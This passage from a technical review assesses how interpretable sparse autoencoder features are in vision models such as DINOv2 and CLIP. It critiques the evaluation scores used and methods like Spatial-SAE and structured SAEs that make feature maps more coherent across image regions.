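These SAEs reconstructed the tokens well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but no average prediction score reached 0.5. Even a poor explanation can score well. The language model's explanation of one feature, that it responds to green vegetation, scored 0.76. But the examples the model had seen included a patch of blue and white sky with an activation of 6 out of 10, higher than that of a patch of grass.

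Chiaburu and colleagues also compared seven measures across the 27 SAEs: the two interpretability scores above, reconstruction, sparsity, the distance of atoms from real tokens, the largest overlap between two atoms, and the share of feature pairs ever active on the same image. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, none of which included an interpretability score. The two interpretability scores did not correlate with each other either. Sparser SAEs had larger overlaps between atoms, although the linear representation hypothesis suggests that sparsity should come with small overlaps. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these measures alone can establish that a vision SAE is interpretable.

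That conclusion is sound, but the missing correlations have some ordinary causes. The share of feature pairs active together was at or near its maximum in almost every SAE, so it varied too little to correlate much with anything. The paper's formula for the monosemanticity score divides by the number of image pairs instead of by the total weight. In the rabbit example, this lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.25, and adding 97 images on which the feature is inactive lowers it further to 0.00015. A sparse feature therefore scores badly even if it responds only to rabbits. Consistent with this, the score fell steadily from the densest SAE type to the sparsest in all nine combinations of vision model and image collection.

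The SAEs are also unusually dense. The version of DINOv2 in this study has 384 dimensions, and the TopK SAE used about six times that many active atoms on each patch. That many atoms must be linearly dependent, so the same atoms with different positive coefficients can produce exactly the same reconstruction. Poor prediction scores are therefore unsurprising, and they are weak evidence about SAEs with 8 or 32 active atoms. Finally, a correlation across 27 SAEs compares whole dictionaries, so it does not show whether the features in one dictionary that score well on one measure also score well on the other.

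On birds, the SAE's ReLU features had a higher average prediction score than the individual coordinates of DINOv2's last layer (0.35 compared with 0.28). But the coordinates had a higher monosemanticity score (0.060 compared with 0.050). In language models, SAEs trained on random networks can have interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real networks, which is another reason not to rely on such a score alone.

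### Annotated concepts and controlled changes

With human annotations, a language model doesn't have to generate the label for a feature. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match SAE features to concepts that people have marked in two image collections, one of birds and one of everyday scenes. They then test the matches on two synthetic collections, synCUB and synCOCO, which they built to vary chosen attributes in a controlled way.

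The second step matters because attributes in photographs occur together. If most birds with red wings in a collection belong to one species, a feature for the species will match the annotation "red wings" very well. Changing only the wing colour distinguishes the two, because a colour feature should respond much more than a species feature. The same method could test the brown-fur feature with images of brown animals without fur and furry animals of other colours. The method cannot discover a unit that nobody has annotated, and many of DINOv2's features, such as those for register tokens, have no counterpart in a list of bird attributes.

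Annotations can also help identify missing concepts. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni (2026) reports that SAEs trained on large vision-language models often lack concepts that users want. Most of the features they do learn score low on interpretability, steerability (how well changing the feature controls the output), or both. Kulkarni removes the features of little use and adds new ones for a list of concepts that the user supplies. This improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, but the added features correspond to units of image content because a person chose the concepts.

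### One patch or the whole image

A correct label may not specify exactly what a feature responds to. A feature labeled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur on one patch. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) calls this difference the feature's information scope and measures it in CLIP.

Ro and colleagues cut two crops from the same image, one shifted by a single patch down and to the right. Nearly all the patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but each shared patch has a different position and slightly different surroundings in the second crop. If a feature depends only on the patch's own content, its activation map over the shared patches should stay the same. They measure how far the activity moves, as a fraction of the diagonal of the shared area, and average this over the five images that activate the feature most.

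Most features moved little, but a separate group moved a lot. In the smallest of three CLIP models, the cutoff between the two groups was 0.14, or an average shift of about 2.6 patches. By this standard, 29% of that model's features depended strongly on context, compared with 15% and 32% in the two larger models.

The unstable features were mostly active on a few patches whose tokens are unusually long vectors. Vision transformers often produce such tokens in plain background areas and use them to store information about the whole image. In the smallest model, the unstable features had an average total activation of 83 on these tokens and less than 2 on the others. So a heatmap of such a feature may highlight an empty corner of sky unrelated to what the feature represents.

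Removing the stable features cut the smallest model's score for labelling regions from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the unstable ones left it at 26.0. The stable group contained 70% of the features, which partly explains its greater importance. The classification results were less regular. In the model with the highest image resolution, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.9% without the stable features and to 82.1% without the unstable ones.

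The measure tests whether a feature stays in place, which is not quite the same as whether it is local. DINOv2's off-object features depend on something elsewhere in the picture. Because the rabbit stays where it is in both crops, such a feature's map would probably hardly move, and the measure would count it as local. Masking the rest of the image would test locality more directly.

Vision models also differ in how well their image tokens preserve the location of content. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected vision models to a language model and interpreted the image tokens with an SAE trained on text. They selected active features whose labels named an object in the picture and checked whether the most active token lay inside the object's bounding box. It did 93% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20% for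 CLIP. These figures also depend on the trained layer that connects the two models, and CLIP improved with other language models but stayed well below DINOv2. CLIP is therefore a much worse candidate than DINOv2 for interpreting features as parts with a location in the image.

### Objects with holes

Ordinary SAEs often split one object across several atoms, and each atom's map has gaps where the object continues. A "staircase" feature, for example, may be active on some steps but not on the ones between them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) attributes this fragmentation to the training loss.

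The loss is the sum of each patch's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, so shuffling an image's patches together with their codes does not change it. The loss therefore does not favour a feature that covers a whole object over one that is active on the same number of scattered patches. In statistical terms, training treats the atoms used for each patch as independent of those used for its neighbours.

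Real activations violate this assumption. On DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its token better than an equal number of random patches from the same image did. Because neighbouring tokens are similar, an ordinary SAE will often give them similar codes. But when two atoms can explain a token almost equally well, the loss doesn't encourage the SAE to choose the one it uses for the next patch.

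Mencattini and colleagues propose an alternative, Spatial-SAE, which splits each patch's code into two parts:

z = s + r

The smooth code s represents content that a patch shares with its neighbours, and the local code r represents boundaries, small objects and other details. Training adds a cost for differences between the smooth codes of neighbouring patches,

Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours. Suppose an object covers five patches in a row, with one empty patch at each end. A feature with the map 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 changes twice and costs 2. With a hole in the middle, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, it changes four times and costs 4. For the local code the rule is reversed, so activity that differs from its surroundings is cheaper.

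The encoder predicts a patch's smooth code from the 12 nearest patches, without using the patch itself. It subtracts the result from the token and encodes the remainder as the local code. Each code has its own atoms, and the total number of atoms and the number of active atoms are the same as in the ordinary SAE.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial images with known atoms, some active over smooth regions and others in small patterns. They made 300 comparisons for each of four SAE types. Spatial-SAE recovered the true atoms better in an average of 288 comparisons per type, and in all 300 for both TopK and BatchTopK. It reconstructed the tokens better in every JumpReLU comparison but worse in every comparison for the other three types.

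This advantage is weaker evidence than it looks. In the artificial test, Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of each token as separate inputs, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a second set of tests, a version with separate inputs but no spatial penalty beat the ordinary SAE in 99% of settings. Adding a weak spatial penalty improved recovery further in 96% of settings, and a strong one did so in 64%. The spatial penalty helps when its strength is right, but much of the gain over the ordinary SAE came from the separate inputs, which nobody has for a real model.

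### Finding regions or imposing them

On DINOv2, Spatial-SAE had to infer both parts from the tokens. Mencattini and colleagues used photographs in which people had labelled every pixel as sky, wall, person and so on. For each class, they found the feature whose map best overlapped the labelled area, then expressed that feature's F1 score as a percentage of the score of a classifier trained on the labels. A value of 100 means the feature marks the class as well as the classifier does.

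With 16 active atoms, the TopK version rose from 57.5 to 65.4 on this measure, and the other three SAE types gained about 4 to 5 points. However, the variance explained by the TopK version fell from 70.4% to 52.4%. Mencattini and colleagues had expected a better match to come with lower accuracy. They argue that the most accurate dictionary for a given sparsity can be one whose atoms mix several concepts, and the results for their ordinary SAEs are consistent with this. As the number of active atoms in the TopK SAE increased from 8 to 256, the variance explained rose from 61% to 91%, but the match with the labelled classes fell from 58.0 to 48.0.

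Because the two quantities pull against each other, it matters whether the comparison fixes sparsity or reconstruction. The published results for TopK allow both.

| SAE | Active atoms | Variance explained | Match with classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 |
| Spatial | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
| Ordinary | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 |
| Spatial | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

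At equal sparsity, Spatial-SAE scores 8 points higher than the ordinary SAE. At equal reconstruction, its lead is 3 points when both explain 61% of the variance and disappears when they explain about 70%. Among ReLU SAEs that explain 66%, the ordinary version scores higher, 49.1 to 44.8. Comparing at equal reconstruction puts Spatial-SAE at a disadvantage because it then needs many more active atoms, but the comparison shows that much of the improvement comes from leaving part of the activations unexplained.

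The unexplained part is mainly fine detail. The ordinary SAE's advantage in variance explained grew from 0.11 for content that changes slowly across the image to 0.37 for content that changes from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues describe this as detail that contains no concepts. This description is hard to reconcile with the outline features of Fel, Wang and colleagues, which follow narrow contours and include all of the 50 most important features for labelling regions. The local code should capture such features, but reconstruction is the best test of whether it does, and most of the reconstruction loss is in fine detail.

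The measures also favour region-shaped maps. The labels are whole objects and surfaces, so a feature for outlines or for the colour brown can never match one well. The researchers computed each class's score only on images that contain the class, so a grass feature's score does not fall if the feature is also active on carpets in other pictures. A language model that was not told which SAE each feature came from also rated the features higher with Spatial-SAE for all four types. One of its two scales gave the highest mark only to maps that cover an object completely and tightly. The other scale measured whether the highlighted regions show the same thing in different images. It is better evidence, because a method could fill in regions without making them consistent.

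Some holes may also appear because the feature is absent there. A vision transformer can use the token for a patch inside an object to store information about the rest of the image, and that token might then lack the object's feature. An encoder that predicts the patch from its neighbours would fill the hole anyway. Ablation could help show whether the hole should be filled. If the model's later layers process the filled patch like the rest of the object, the ordinary SAE missed the feature; otherwise, Spatial-SAE added it.

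Liao, Yang and Wei (July 2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, impose regions more directly. Using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, they group the patches of each image by how much they attend to each other and how close together they are. Training then encourages all patches in a group to share a few features and discourages any one feature from being active in several groups. In one layer, the average overlap between a feature's map and its best-matching group rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Unlike Spatial-SAE, this method barely affected reconstruction, which still explained over 99% of the variance, and it used fewer active features.

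However, the same clustering procedure produced the groups for both training and this evaluation, so the higher overlap mostly confirms that the training worked. More independent evidence comes from an early layer, where the share of features with matching explanations for images and text rose by 4.3%, although the added rules applied only to image patches.

The rule against appearing in several groups also favours features for objects over features for properties that several objects share. The penalty for each feature is the square of its total strength over all groups. A "brown" feature active at strength 1 on both a rabbit and a fence has a penalty of 2² = 4, while separate features for the brown of the rabbit and the brown of the fence have a combined penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. In Casati and Varzi's account of maps, by contrast, everything of one colour is a single unit, however scattered.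 Spatial-SAE is less strict because it penalises the edges of a feature's map rather than the number of objects on which the feature appears, but it also penalises large connected areas less than scattered ones.

### Whether the stable features are the interpretable ones

A direct test would measure each feature's probability of reappearing under a new seed and how well its label predicts its activity, then correlate the two. The GPT-2 experiments provide a partial answer for language models, since many features of the random network had good explanations but did not recur. For vision models, the evidence is indirect and comes from comparing whole dictionaries.

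Some evidence suggests that features can be interpretable without being stable across training runs. MP-SAE had the highest prediction scores in six of the nine combinations of vision model and image collection that Chiaburu and colleagues tested. Yet when Choi and colleagues compared seeds, matched MP-SAE features were often active on different tokens. The two experiments used different settings, so they only hint at this. Results for the archetypal SAE instead suggest that the two properties go together. It found the objects in collages more accurately than an ordinary SAE and also agreed better between runs, but its runs began from the same dictionary.

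Dictionaries trained with different seeds can also get similar average scores without learning the same features. Mencattini and colleagues trained their DINOv2 SAEs with five seeds, and the ordinary TopK SAE's match with the labelled classes had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. The five dictionaries could have scored this similarly with different features, as long as each dictionary's features covered the sky, the walls and the grass about as well as the others' did.

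The features that are active most often tend to be the most stable, at least in SigLIP and in language models. In Fel, Wang and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2, the three most frequent features encode position in the frame. If the same tendency holds in DINOv2, the features most likely to reappear when the dictionary is retrained would include some that are easy to interpret but don't correspond to any part of what the picture shows.
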